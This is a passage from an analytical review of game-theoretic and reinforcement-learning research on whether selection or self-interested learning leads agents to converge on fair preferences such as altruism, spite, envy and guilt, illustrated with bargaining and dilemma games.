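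If this is right, selection can lead a population to behave in one way without determining which of two different values produces that behaviour. Alger and Weibull's theorem has the same limit, since it excludes newcomers that behave like the residents. The difference matters when predicting what agents will do in new situations, where a wish to help others and a wish to act on a universal rule may lead to different choices.

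### When agents choose their partners

In Alger and Weibull's model, assortment is exogenous and agents can't refuse a partner. In Wang and Wu's model, two agents can leave their current partners if both would prefer to be paired with each other. An agent's type then affects both whom it ends up with and how it plays.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a joint project earns the most when one partner gets 6 and the other gets 2. An agent that cares only about the total is as happy with 2 as with 6, so a selfish partner can take the better role every time. But purely selfish agents may be unable to sustain the project at all, because each would increase its own share in ways that reduced the total.

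Wang and Wu find that when types are visible, agents can do well by caring first about achieving the highest total with their partner, and only then about their own payoff. Two such agents, each receiving a payoff of 2, can leave their partners, pair up with each other and draw lots for the roles, which gives each an average of 4. The result is efficient play and equal average payoffs.

This is one of the better cases for convergence on fair *behaviour*, because it needs no designer, no externally imposed assortment and no limit on how clever the agents are. However, these agents don't value equality. They would take 6 every time if a partner allowed it, and they get equal shares only because their partners can leave. Wang and Wu also find that the ranking is essential. For any weighted average of selfishness and concern for the total, agents with that preference lose to some other type in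 at least one game.

When types are hidden, this arrangement can break down. An agent may stay with a bad partner because it can't be sure that one who seems better won't exploit it. The agents that still do well are those Wang and Wu call *parochial*. They care only about interactions with their own type, and within those interactions they want the highest total. They risk nothing by leaving a partner of another type, because they get no satisfaction from that partner. Over time they sort themselves into groups and cooperate efficiently inside them.

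Wang and Wu's result means that selection does not always favour selfishness when preferences are hidden, but it doesn't support convergence on general fairness. Two parochial types could coexist, earning the same and indifferent to each other. Their values would have the same form but benefit different groups, and an outsider could expect nothing from either.

### How one process produces altruism and spite

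In the prisoner's dilemma, agents choose between two actions. When they can choose how much of something to do, selection can adjust how much they care about each other, and it doesn't always adjust it upward. Bester and Güth (1998) introduced the standard example, and Possajennikov (2000) extended it. Two agents each choose an action, a, and agent i earns

uᵢ = aᵢ × (k × aⱼ + m − aᵢ)

Here m is a positive constant, and k is the *externality*, the effect of one agent's action on the other's payoff. If k is positive, the actions might be the efforts of two workshops that supply each other with parts. If k is −1, the formula is the textbook model of two firms selling the same product, where a is a firm's output and each extra unit lowers the price for both.

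Each agent i wants to maximise its own payoff plus αᵢ times its partner's. A positive α is altruism and a negative one is spite. Both agents know both values of α. The stable value of α follows in three steps.

First, agent i raises its action until a further increase would no longer improve the outcome by its own lights. This happens when

k × aⱼ + m − 2aᵢ + αᵢ × k × aⱼ = 0

By the same reasoning, each unit that agent i adds to its action changes agent j's action by k(1 + αⱼ)/2.

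Second, consider which action would earn agent i the most *material* payoff once it takes j's response into account. That action satisfies

k × aⱼ + m − 2aᵢ + aᵢ × k × k(1 + αⱼ)/2 = 0

The two conditions differ only in their last terms, so agent i's preferences lead it to the most profitable action when αᵢ × aⱼ equals aᵢ × k(1 + αⱼ)/2.

Third, in a stable population both agents have the same α and choose the same action, so the actions cancel. This leaves α = k(1 + α)/2, and therefore

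α = k/(2 − k)

The stable preference is altruism of 1/3 when k is 0.5 and spite of −1/3 when k is −1. The table gives each agent's payoff when m is 12.

| Externality (k) | Stable concern for the other (α) | Both selfish | Both at the stable α | Both count the other's payoff fully (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 64 | 67.5 | 72 |
| −1 | −1/3 | 16 | 13.5 | 18 |

The stable preference benefits everyone in the first row and harms everyone in the second. Spite spreads anyway because the first spiteful firm profits from it. That firm produces more than its selfish rival would like, and the rival, seeing that it won't cut back, reduces its own output. The spiteful firm earns 17.3 and the rival earns 13.0, whereas two selfish firms would have earned 16 each. Once every firm is spiteful, none of them cuts back and each earns 13.5.

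The first altruist gains in a similar way. It works harder than a selfish agent would, and its partner responds by working harder too. The altruist earns 64.3 instead of 64, while its selfish partner earns 66.9. In both cases, caring about the other agent's payoff acts as a commitment that changes what the other agent does. If preferences are hidden, the partner can't respond to them, and Possajennikov finds in *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* that only selfishness is then stable.

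Heifetz and colleagues show how general this mechanism is. A bias in an agent's preferences affects its payoff directly, because the agent no longer maximises that payoff, and indirectly, because others respond to the bias. If the agent starts out selfish, a very small bias has a negligible direct effect, since the agent was already at the top of its payoff curve, where the curve is flat. The indirect effect usually isn't negligible. In almost every game, some amount of almost any bias, including overconfidence, altruism and spite, is therefore beneficial.

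They also find that the direction of the surviving bias depends on whether the other agent's action helps or harms, whether more of that action makes one's own action more or less worthwhile, and whether the bias makes an agent do more or less. When the bias is concern about the other agent's payoff, altruism survives if each agent's action makes the other's more worthwhile, and spite survives if it makes the other's less worthwhile.

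Under certain conditions, Heifetz and colleagues prove that a population ends up with a single type from any starting mixture that includes every type. This is stronger than evolutionary stability, which means only that a population would stay at some type if it got there. It is also very close to the definition of value convergence, since the agents end up with the same values whatever values they began with. The proof applies when the game has one equilibrium for every pair of types, and when repeatedly discarding types that always earn less than some other type leaves only one. The population still converges in two extensions, one where agents see each other's preferences only some of the time and one where signalling them lowers an agent's payoff.

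This theorem supports the claim that values converge within a population, but not that they converge on fairness, which it undermines. It guarantees one end point for each game, and the end points differ between games. Under the same kind of selection, two populations of equally rational agents become altruistic in one game and spiteful in the other.

Even a single game may not produce a single type. Cheikbossian and Peña (2026), in *Evolutionary branching of social preferences in a public good provision game*, study groups whose members contribute effort to a shared product. If the efforts are complementary enough, meaning that one member's work makes another's more useful, the population settles on one level of concern for others. In one case, each agent in a pair ends up giving the other's payoff 1/3 the weight of its own. The stable preference is more selfish in larger groups, and for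 groups of ten the same formula gives a weight of only 0.09.

When members' efforts can easily replace each other, the population may split. Selection first moves everyone to the same intermediate level of concern for others. But an agent that then cares slightly more or slightly less than the rest earns more than they do, so the population divides into two or more types that diverge and coexist. Earlier models missed this possibility because they usually assumed that an agent's earnings have a single peak as its concern for others varies. Cheikbossian and Peña show that this assumption can fail even when earnings have a single peak as the agent's *effort* varies. Selection itself produces the variety in their model, so more time or stronger competition would not remove it.

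### Fixed commitments and the cost of complexity

Altruism and spite benefit an agent in the externality game because the other agent responds to them. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton add agents that ignore their partner's preferences and always play one fixed action.

In the game with k at 0.5 and m at 12, selfish agents both play 8. If an altruist meets an agent that always plays 8, it plays 8.67 and earns 63.6, while a selfish agent in its place would play 8 and earn 64. The altruist earns less because its opponent doesn't raise its own effort in response.

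Altruists are no longer secure in their own population either. They play 9 with each other and earn 67.5. An agent that always plays 9 earns the same among them, so selection doesn't remove it, and such agents can accumulate by chance. If they became common, a selfish agent could play 8.25 against them and earn 68.1.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove the general result for a class of games that includes this one. A population that always plays the selfish equilibrium action can resist invasion in a weak sense, because newcomers can at best tie with it. The same is true of a population with the altruistic or spiteful preference from the formula. Neither population is evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, so the earlier finding that selection leads to altruism or spite depended on excluding fixed actions.

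Working out a best reply to each partner takes more computation than always playing the same action. If that computation reduces fitness even slightly, it breaks the tie between the two strategies, and the only stable one is to play the selfish equilibrium action every time. These agents behave selfishly, but it would be odd to say that they have selfish values, because they don't weigh outcomes.

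The penalty for complexity also blocks the secret handshake, in which an agent matches the residents when it meets them and cooperates with its own kind. This requires a more complicated rule than a fixed action, and the agent can't make up the lost fitness while it is rare. Dekel and his co-authors conclude that agents with visible preferences end up efficient, but this holds only if complicated strategies carry no penalty.

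Selection can favour preferences over fixed actions when agents play more than one game. An agent that relies on fixed actions may need a different one for every game, while an agent with a single concern for others can use it to choose its action in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues simulated populations of ten agents that played two versions of the externality game, and penalised them for every separate number that their strategy had to store. When this penalty was high enough, agents with altruistic or spiteful preferences took over again.

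The winning preference depended on the mixture of games. With equal numbers of games at k = 0.5 and k = −0.5, the agents became somewhat altruistic. When one game had a strong harmful externality of −0.75 and the other a weak helpful one of 0.05, the population became spiteful even if only about a tenth of its games were harmful. Adding more harmful games made little difference. Rare but intense conflicts could therefore shape how agents treat each other in every game. The switch to a general preference did not always benefit the agents. When nine tenths of the games were harmful, they ended up with almost the lowest total payoff of any population in that comparison.

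These simulations show which general preference wins if any does. They are weaker evidence of how often a general preference will win, because in each experiment DiGiovanni and colleagues set the penalty for stored numbers at about the smallest value that nearly always produced this result. That penalty was 100 to 200 times the one for computing a best reply. They concede that this may look unrealistically large, but reply that an agent has to learn to compute best replies only once, while it has to learn a separate habit for every new situation and recognise when to use it.

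That reply is plausible for animals and people but weaker for very capable agents, which might learn and store a separate rule for each situation with almost no effort. In the simulations, a general preference also had to be the same in every game, whereas Alger and Weibull's agents can be moral in one kind of interaction and selfish in another. If an agent can easily tell its situations apart and adapt to each one, it has no reason in these models to carry a single concern for others, whether kind or spiteful, from one to the next.

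## Does selection favour a dislike of inequality in particular?

A dislike of inequality combines envy and guilt, and selection can affect them differently because they apply in different situations. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) gives formulas for a prisoner's dilemma in which guilt applies to an agent that exploits a cooperator and envy applies to the exploited cooperator. Guilt can therefore make exploiting a cooperator less attractive than cooperating, as in the earlier example. With the same payoffs, an envy weight of 0.5 lowers the value of being exploited from 0 to −2.5, so envy only makes cooperating less attractive.

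Economists have put both preferences under selection, mostly in games about dividing a sum of money. Envy usually does better there.

### Selection in the dictator and ultimatum games

In *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, Güth and Napel (2005) compared two games in which a proposer divides a sum with a responder. In the dictator game, the responder must accept what it is given. In the ultimatum game, it can reject the offer, which leaves both agents with nothing. Agents play each partner only once, take either role with equal probability and can see each other's preferences. Their fitness is the money they collect.

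The dictator game selects against generosity. When an agent that gives half plays one that gives nothing, the generous agent gets half the sum as proposer and nothing as responder, so it averages a quarter while the other averages three quarters. Selection stops acting on an agent's dislike of inequality once that dislike is too weak to change what the agent gives, so a faint dislike can survive.

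In the ultimatum game, a responder benefits from disliking inequality because the proposer can see that the responder would reject a low offer. Güth and Napel assume that a responder values an offer at its own share minus i times the square root of the gap between the shares, where i is the strength of its aversion. A responder with i = 0 accepts anything. With i = 0.354 it rejects offers below 25 percent of the sum, and with i = 1 it rejects offers below 41 percent. A selfish proposer offers the least the responder will accept, so a more averse responder gets more.

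The same aversion may also make an agent too generous when it is the proposer. Güth and Napel tried two formulas for how a proposer feels about being ahead and got different results.

The first formula uses the square root again, so closing the last small gap matters more to the proposer than narrowing a large one. The proposer therefore offers either the minimum or an equal split. At i = 0.354, it is indifferent between giving 25 percent and half. An agent with slightly more aversion would get slightly better offers as responder, but would give away an extra quarter of the sum as proposer. So selection stops increasing aversion at 0.354, and proposers keep 75 percent.

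The second formula squares the gap, so the proposer strongly dislikes large gaps and barely minds small ones. As its aversion increases, the proposer becomes more generous only gradually, and among agents with similar aversions its generosity stays below what the responder demands. More aversion brings better offers without making the agent give away more than it has to. The aversion grows without limit, and the shares approach an equal split.

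Both populations evolved under the same rules and dislike inequality. Whether they split the money 75-25 or equally depends on a detail of the formula that the modellers chose in advance and that nobody has measured in artificial agents.

### When one aversion has to serve in both games

An agent that could have a separate aversion to inequality for each game would keep everything in the dictator game and offer a large share in the ultimatum game. Güth and Napel think this is too inconsistent to be plausible, so they also studied agents that play a mixture of the two games with the same aversion in both.

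With the square-root formula, mixing the games changes nothing, because selection in the ultimatum game favours a level of 0.354, and a dictator gives nothing unless the level is above 0.5.

With the squared formula, a dictator starts to give when i rises above 1. To see whether selection pushes i past that point, one can compare what a small increase gains and loses there. In the ultimatum game, an agent at i = 1 gains about 0.061 of the sum, on average, per unit of extra aversion. In the dictator game, it loses 0.25 per unit. If λ is the share of encounters that are ultimatum games, the increase is worthwhile when

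0.061 × λ > 0.25 × (1 − λ)

which requires λ to be above about 0.805. Ultimatum games therefore have to be more than four times as common as dictator games before selection produces agents that give money away when nobody can punish them for keeping it.

| Share of encounters that are ultimatum games | Offer in the ultimatum game | Gift in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80.5% | 41% | 0% |
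| 90% | 49% | 38% |
| Close to 100% | Nearly 50% | Nearly 50% |

The last two rows are some of the best evidence that selection can produce fairness that is not just strategic. A dictator that gives away 38 percent of the sum gains nothing from it in that game. It gives because it acquired a general dislike of inequality in games where that dislike was useful.

However, the agent is generous only if it can't feel differently about the two games. An agent that could tell them apart would keep its aversion to inequality in the ultimatum game and drop it when playing the dictator, and would earn more. Very capable agents should be able to tell the games apart easily.

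### Why envy grows and guilt does not

In these two games, only the responder ever falls behind and only the proposer is ever ahead. So if an agent's aversion to inequality can evolve separately in each role, its envy (dislike of being behind) and its guilt (dislike of being ahead) evolve separately. Envy gets a responder better offers, while guilt only leads a proposer to give more than it needs to. Güth and Napel conclude that envy grows to a significant level and guilt becomes too weak to notice. Proposers then split the sum equally in the ultimatum game and keep all of it in the dictator game, whatever the mixture of games.

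Guilt might do better where an agent can be ahead of one partner and behind another. Güth and Napel tested this by adding a third agent to the ultimatum game. This agent receives whatever the proposer assigns to it and cannot reject the deal. A responder that feels guilty about being ahead of the third agent finds any deal a little less attractive, so the proposer must offer the responder more to get it to accept. Mild guilt therefore increases the responder's earnings, but strong guilt does not, because the responder then wants some of the money to go to the third agent.

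When Güth and Napel combined all three games, guilt settled at the highest level at which dictators still gave nothing. The proposer and the responder each took half the sum. The third agent got nothing, although the responder's guilt was about having more than that agent.

Other preferences can also produce equal splits. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2006), in *Reciprocity*, used the same two games but let agents evolve a taste for reciprocity, rewarding kind treatment and punishing unkind treatment. The agents evolved a strong taste for reciprocity and little interest in equality as such, but an observer who saw only their offers could easily mistake them for egalitarians.

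Güth and Napel concede that their conclusions would change if agents could not learn each other's preferences. But in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) prove that in small groups a preference for punishing unfair offers can evolve even when agents interact anonymously, and proposers then almost always split the money equally. In a small group, one more agent that rejects low offers noticeably raises the proposers' risk of rejection, so the agent can benefit without anyone identifying it. Huck and Oechssler stress that the proposers split the money equally to avoid rejection, not out of "true fairness".

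Differences in power also matter. *Will Equity Evolve?* examines whether a habit of dividing equitably and ignoring strategic advantages is evolutionarily stable. When the parties have nearly equal power, this habit can be stable, but so can the habit of exploiting every advantage. When one side is clearly stronger, equity is not stable. This limits what any of these models can imply about advanced agents dealing with weaker ones, including the third agent in Güth and Napel's game.

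### Envy and punishment in a group project

Bargaining games involve a fixed sum, whereas agents in Cleanup and Harvest can increase or destroy what they share. Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, simulated a problem closer to Cleanup and Harvest. Four agents choose how much to contribute to a project, which returns 1.6 units for every unit they put in. The program divides the return equally among them, so a contributor gets back only 0.4 for each unit. Agents then see what the others contributed and can spend units to punish anyone who contributed less than they did. Each unit spent takes 3 from the target.

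An agent inherits a level of contribution, a willingness to punish and a rule for when to change the first two. Hetzer and Sornette call this rule a preference. An agent with the selfish rule changes its behaviour at random whenever it earned less than in the previous round. The other six rules respond to comparisons with the rest of the group, and they differ in two ways. Some respond to being behind, some to being ahead and some to both. Some depend only on earnings, while others also depend on what each agent contributed.

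In each of Hetzer and Sornette's six contests, the same rule took over a population that had started with only a rival type. An agent with this rule changes its behaviour when it has contributed at least as much as the others but earned no more than they did. The rivals included selfishness, the two rules that respond only to being ahead, and plain envy, which ignores contributions.

The population also learned to punish at about the same rate as students in Zurich and Boston had in three earlier experiments, though nobody had fitted the simulation to that rate. The typical agent with the winning rule punished a free-rider by spending about a quarter of the difference between their contributions. If one agent contributes 10 units less than each of the three others, it saves 6 units but loses 22.5 when the others each spend 2.5 to punish it.

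This is good evidence that selection can favour something like envy over both selfishness and guilt. Hetzer and Sornette go further and write that evolution "inevitably" pushes agents toward a sense of fairness. That claim is too strong for three reasons.

First, the rules are partly methods of learning. Selfish agents did badly largely because their earnings kept fluctuating, which led them to keep changing their behaviour. Agents with the winning rule found a stable arrangement and stopped changing. A selfish agent that was better at deciding when to change might have done just as well.

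Second, each agent competed for survival with the same three agents it played with. The amount an agent had to consume to survive rose and fell with its group's average earnings, and newborn agents inherited from the surviving members. Under these conditions an agent can gain by making its neighbours poorer, and giving up 1 unit to remove 3 is an efficient way to do that. Doing so would be much less worthwhile in a large population with changing partners.

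Third, Hetzer and Sornette let agents punish only those who had contributed less, although people in some cultures also punish generous members. An envious agent in their model could therefore act on its envy only in ways that helped the group.

A companion model in *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013) also has two possible end states. Agents converge on either defection or coordination, depending on which preferences are most common.

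### What this implies about the designed agents

In the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, guilt led agents to solve Cleanup, and envy did not help there. If selection tends to strengthen envy and remove guilt, it would tend to remove the preference the designers relied on.

However, this tendency comes mostly from games about dividing a sum, where an agent that feels guilt hands over money and gets nothing back. In a dilemma, a visible dislike of exploiting others can attract cooperation, as it did for the guilty agents in the previous section's prisoner's dilemma.

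In the model in Müller's *The evolution of inequality aversion in a simplified game of life*, whether a dislike of inequality is an advantage depends on the game being played. The full game of life combines a dilemma, a coordination problem and a distribution problem. When agents play only the dilemma, those that dislike inequality have an advantage throughout. When they play only the distribution game, a dislike of inequality is a disadvantage throughout for players whom the game favours. These players would have to give something up, so their aversion works like guilt. Müller uses the combined game to check these strong predictions, since agents in the real world face all three kinds of problem.

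Müller's result does not imply that selection favours guilt in Cleanup, even though Cleanup is a dilemma. Guilt can attract cooperation only if the partner's choice depends on it, and in Cleanup a selfish agent gets its apples whether or not it helps, because the guilty agents clean the river anyway. The evolved reward networks of Wang and colleagues are consistent with this, since concern for others did not become common in Cleanup when each agent's own earnings determined its fitness.

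Harvest looks more promising for selection because a single envious agent policed the group by fining those who took too much, much like the punishment in Hetzer and Sornette's model. But the envious agent loses reward each time it fines another agent, while the whole group gets the apples that grow back. Its envy would spread only if the extra apples it ate outweighed this loss, or if it gained a selective advantage from making its neighbours poorer. In the second case, selection would favour fining restrained agents as well as greedy ones.

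### A bargaining game in which fairness wins

The best result for convergence on fairness comes from Torsell, whose agents cannot see each other's preferences and do not know how common each type is.

The agents play a version of the cake game that Skyrms studied, in which each demands 2.5, 5 or 7.5 units from a total of 10. The same pair plays 50 rounds. Each agent starts with random beliefs about its partner and cannot plan ahead or bluff. In every round it makes the demand it expects to like best, then adjusts its beliefs according to what its partner demanded.

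Selfish agents care only about their own share. Fair-minded agents value an outcome at their own share minus a quarter of the gap between the two shares, whoever is ahead, so they weigh envy and guilt equally. Torsell ran 100,000 simulated lifetimes for each pairing. A pair that split the good equally from the first round would earn 250 each.

| Pair | Average rounds before a stable agreement | Lifetimes ending in an equal split | Average earnings |
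|---|---|---|---|
| Two selfish agents | 6.1 | 82% | 228 each |
| One selfish, one fair-minded | 4.9 | 90% | Selfish 223, fair-minded 236 |
| Two fair-minded agents | 2.8 | 95% | 234 each |

Fair-minded agents earn more than selfish ones against either type of partner. Against a selfish partner, a fair-minded agent earns 236 and a selfish agent 228; against a fair-minded partner, they earn 234 and 223. Fair-minded agents therefore become more common at every mixture of the two types, and selection eventually eliminates the selfish agents. In a further test with populations of 200 and an element of chance, the fair-minded type took over in 990 of 1,000 runs. Selfish agents took over in the other ten, all of which began with very few fair-minded agents.

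Fair-minded agents have an advantage partly because they reach agreement faster. A selfish agent's best demand changes as its beliefs change, so two selfish agents often make incompatible demands and waste some or all of the good. A fair-minded agent demands half under most beliefs, so two such agents soon make matching demands.

The rest comes from refusing low shares. Suppose an agent thinks its partner will demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish agent gives in and demands 2.5 once it thinks a demand of 7.5 is more than 50 percent likely, while a fair-minded agent gives in only above 71 percent. Fair-minded agents are also more reluctant to demand 7.5 themselves, but only slightly. When the partner will demand either 2.5 or 5, a selfish agent tries for 7.5 if it thinks 2.5 is more than 67 percent likely, compared with 73 percent for a fair-minded agent. So when a selfish and a fair-minded agent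 ended with an unequal division, the fair-minded one usually got the larger share. It did so in 7.2 percent of lifetimes, compared with 2.1 percent for the selfish agent.

Envy makes agents refuse low shares, and guilt makes them reluctant to demand high ones. Torsell used one weight for both, so the simulations do not show whether guilt would survive if it could evolve separately. It might, since it helps two agents agree quickly. But an agent with only envy would refuse low shares just as firmly and be more willing to take high ones.

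### Why hidden preferences can favour fairness here

Torsell's result is consistent with the theorem that when preferences are hidden and agents meet at random, stable populations act as if everyone cared only about their own earnings, because selfish agents can also agree on an equal split. If the partner demands 5, demanding 5 is the most profitable reply, since demanding 7.5 earns nothing and demanding 2.5 earns less. A selfish newcomer therefore can't exploit a population that always splits equally, whereas it could exploit one that always cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma by defecting.

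The bargaining game also has two unequal equilibria, in which one agent demands 7.5 and the other 2.5. The theorem does not determine which of the three a population will reach. Selection can favour a dislike of inequality because it helps agents reach the equal equilibrium quickly. This suggests more generally that, among agents that can't read each other's preferences, fairness can spread only where the fair outcome is already in each agent's interest once the others expect it.

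*Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* (Kim and Lee, 2023) models a case where this condition fails. Two agents again demand shares, but one goes first, and neither knows the total, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the demands exceed the total, both get nothing. Two selfish agents demand 1/2 and 1/4, so they succeed only a quarter of the time. Since each is equally likely to go first, each earns 0.094 on average.

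When agents can see each other's types, fair-minded agents do better. A selfish agent that goes first lowers its demand because it knows a fair-minded partner will not accept much less than the first agent asks for. With the strongest aversion Kim and Lee considered, the demands are 0.3 and 0.325, and the pair succeeds more often. Averaged over both positions, a fair-minded agent earns 0.119 against a selfish one and 0.115 against its own kind, while a selfish agent earns 0.107 against a fair-minded one. Fair-minded agents therefore earn more than selfish ones at any mixture of the two types.

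When agents know only how common each type is, fair-minded agents lose their advantage. If they are rare, a selfish agent that goes first expects a selfish partner and demands 1/2. A fair-minded partner then demands 0.375, which leaves only a one in eight chance that the total will cover both demands. It earns 0.047 on average, while a selfish partner would have demanded 0.25 and earned 0.063. In Kim and Lee's simulations, selfish agents eliminated the fair-minded ones under most conditions. Both types survived only when the fair-minded ones were common from the start and cared strongly about equality.

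The fair-minded agent in this model loses by acting on its preference unless the first agent has already adjusted to it. In Torsell's game, the partner can learn the preference from 50 rounds of demands, so it doesn't have to see it in advance.

Kim and Lee also placed 100 agents on a circle, where each knew the types of only its closest neighbours and copied neighbours that did better. The population became entirely fair-minded, mostly selfish or mixed, depending on the strength of the aversion to inequality and the initial share of fair-minded agents. Value convergence would require the same result from different starting points.

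### How far the result extends

Torsell's finding holds up well within its own game. Fair-minded agents still won when Torsell changed the unequal demands to 1 and 9, 2 and 8, or 3 and 7, and when extra units mattered less to agents that already had many. With demands of 4 and 6, the advantage almost vanished. Agents of both types earned 222 in every pairing except that of two fair-minded agents, who earned 223 each.

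Stronger aversion to inequality also did better. Torsell tried five weights from 0 to 1. Against every kind of partner, agents with a higher weight earned at least as much as agents with a lower one. At a weight of 1, two fair-minded agents agreed on equal shares in the first round and earned the full 250. If these weights had competed, selection would probably have favoured the strongest dislike of inequality.

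But an agent with a weight of 1 demands half unless it is completely certain what its partner will do. An agent that always demanded half, with no preferences about inequality, would behave almost identically and earn about the same. Selection for demanding half would then not be selection for disliking inequality, as with the fixed actions that DiGiovanni and colleagues studied. Torsell did not include such agents, and does not predict that real populations will dislike inequality, because the model has only two types and one kind of game. Torsell adds that a model that predicted the same fairness everywhere would be hard to reconcile with the large differences between cultures.

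The result is also hard to apply to very capable agents. Under the standard analysis, which assumes that agents go straight to an equilibrium, every pairing in Torsell's main simulations has the same three equilibria and neither type has an advantage. Fair-minded agents win in the simulations because agents start with arbitrary beliefs and lose several rounds while correcting them. The preference for fairness compensates for this limitation, much as the penalty for thirst compensates for one in the experiments by Singh and colleagues. Two selfish agents that could recognise the equal split as the obvious agreement would also earn 250 each, so selection would not favour replacing them. Better reasoning may therefore weaken the case for fairness in this game, whereas if values converge, better reasoning should make agents more alike.

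Animals offer a rough check on how widely selection favours a dislike of inequality. Hetzer and Sornette cite studies of monkeys and apes as evidence that fairness has deep evolutionary roots. A later meta-analysis, *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, pooled experiments in which animals could accept or refuse a reward, and found no evidence that they dislike inequality. By contrast, in every human culture studied so far, children as young as four will give something up to reject a division that leaves them with less than someone else. Many other species live in groups and compete over food, so if a dislike of inequality were useful in most such situations, it should be easier to find. However, the experiments might have missed it because refusing food is a demanding test, and some animals may be unable to compare their reward with another's.

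## Do agents trained only for their own success become fair, and do they value fairness?

In the experiments and models so far, an agent's concern for others came from a designer or from selection over many generations. An agent might also learn to be fair during its own lifetime, even when it is rewarded only for what it earns itself. Selfish agents in Cleanup and Harvest did not learn this, but learners in some simpler games do.

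Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) collect such results in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*. They argue that cooperation, trust and fairness emerge among agents that remember past experience and care about future rewards, with no outside incentive to be good. Their evidence for fairness comes mainly from two studies of the ultimatum game.

### How patient learners reach an equal split

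In the first study, *Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), two agents play the ultimatum game repeatedly, taking turns as proposer. The proposer offers 30, 50 or 80 percent of a sum, and the responder chooses one of the same three figures as the lowest offer it will accept. Each agent's reward is only the share it collects itself.

The agents use Q-learning, a method in which an agent keeps a table of scores, one for each action in each situation. Here the situation is what the proposer offered and what the responder demanded in the previous round. After each round, the agent updates the score of the action it has just taken:

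new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (reward + γ × best score available next)

In this formula, α is the learning rate, which sets how quickly new experience overwrites old. It is unrelated to envy or altruism here. As before, γ is the discount factor, which is higher in a more patient agent. The agent acts at random 1 percent of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest score.

When agents forgot slowly (small α) and cared a lot about the future (large γ), nearly all offers and demands settled at half. Agents that forgot quickly or cared little about the future mostly settled on 30 percent, the lowest offer available, which is what standard theory predicts for self-interested players.

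An agent that is always the responder gives the simplest example of why patience matters. If it refuses an offer of 30 percent, it loses 30 now. If its refusals eventually bring the proposer up to 50, it gains 20 more in every later round. Refusing for up to four rounds is worthwhile when γ is 0.9, but when γ is 0.1, even one refusal loses more than the discounted later gains can make up.

The same calculation suggests that fairness should be harder to reach when the low offer is less unfair, and the simulations show this too. The middle column below gives the calculation for an agent that is always the responder, with γ = 0.9. The last column gives Zheng and colleagues' results for agents that alternated roles. Fixed roles produced much the same pattern.

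| Lowest possible offer | Refusals worth making to reach an equal split | Fair offers and demands |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Up to 15 | Nearly all |
| 25% | Up to 6 | About 80% |
| 45% | None (one refusal only breaks even) | About half |

These responders refuse low offers, as envious agents do in Güth and Napel's model, but they do so to gain more later and have no aversion to inequality.

Even patient agents do not always settle on an equal split. During roughly the first 60,000 rounds, the agents abandon choices that lead to failed deals, along with the offer of 80 percent, which leaves the proposer too little. After that, in some pairs the proposer gives in to the responder's refusals, and they settle at half. In the others, the proposer holds firm, and they settle at 30 percent when the responder goes back to accepting it. The outcome depends on what happens early, because later random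 choices rarely change a preference once it has formed. Zheng and colleagues took their measurements after 100 million rounds, far more bargaining practice than any person gets.

Having only a few possible offers may also help agents reach an equal split. An agent that wants more than 30 percent but can't get 80 can only choose 50. When the options were 40, 50 and 60 percent, demands for 60 still almost disappeared, but agents needed a better memory and more patience to reach an equal split. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that real offers can take any value.

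According to the 2026 review, agents on a grid in the second study, by Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), each learned when to raise, lower or keep their current offer and their current demand, instead of choosing from a fixed menu. They became fairer than agents that copied successful neighbours, and memory and patience again generally helped. Fairness also increased when the two settings that control the size of the adjustments were out of balance, so it depended partly on a detail of how the agents learn.

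### When the partner's response makes cooperation pay

In the ultimatum game, the responder benefits from refusing because the proposer is also learning and will meet it again. Repeated encounters between learners can also support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, which the review also describes, two Q-learners each earned 1 when both cooperated and 0 when both defected. A defector earned 1.2 against a cooperator, who lost 0.2. Agents that retained past experience well and gave enough weight to future rewards reached high levels of cooperation by learning *win-stay, lose-shift*, a rule under which an agent repeats its last action if it went well and switches if it didn't.

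Suppose both agents follow this rule and one of them defects once. It earns 1.2 instead of 1. In the next round, the defector repeats its successful action and the other agent switches, so both defect and earn 0. Then both switch back to cooperation. Compared with cooperating throughout, the defector gains 0.2 in one round and loses 1 in the next, so defecting lowers the discounted return of any agent with γ above 0.2.

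Patient learners also learn to trust. In *Decoding trust* (2024), one agent can give money to another, the money multiplies, and the second agent can return some or keep it all. Agents that took turns in the two roles learned both to invest and to return money if they had good memories and gave weight to rewards in later rounds.

Agents can learn cooperative strategies that researchers had not written down. Su and colleagues trained several agents together to search for good strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, and found one called *memory-two bilateral reciprocity*. It beat most known strategies in direct contests, and cooperation increased when it spread through a simulated population. A competent agent that wants only its own reward can therefore have good reason to cooperate with others that respond to what it does.

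Letting agents leave can also help them cooperate. In a public goods game, like the group project in Hetzer and Sornette's model, a selfish agent does best to contribute nothing if it gets back less than it puts in. On a grid, Q-learners began contributing at a lower return than agents that copied their neighbours. The required return fell further when agents could also stay out of the game, because those that stayed out kept defectors from spreading. However, cooperation did not rise steadily as conditions improved, so more freedom to leave may not always produce more cooperation.

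### Where self-interested learning fails

These successes mostly involve pairs of agents or agents with fixed neighbours. Fan, Song and colleagues, in *Incorporating social payoff into reinforcement learning promotes cooperation*, report that in most studies Q-learning failed to produce cooperation in populations where anyone can meet anyone, or on networks where every agent has a similar position. One would expect this if cooperation depends on the partner's response, because an agent that punishes a stranger improves the stranger's behaviour toward somebody else.

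To fix this, Fan and colleagues added a social payoff to each agent's reward, which is again a designed social reward. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), agents playing the ultimatum game likewise learn from a fairness objective as well as their own payoff. Their fair splits therefore shouldn't be grouped with those in *Decoding fairness*.

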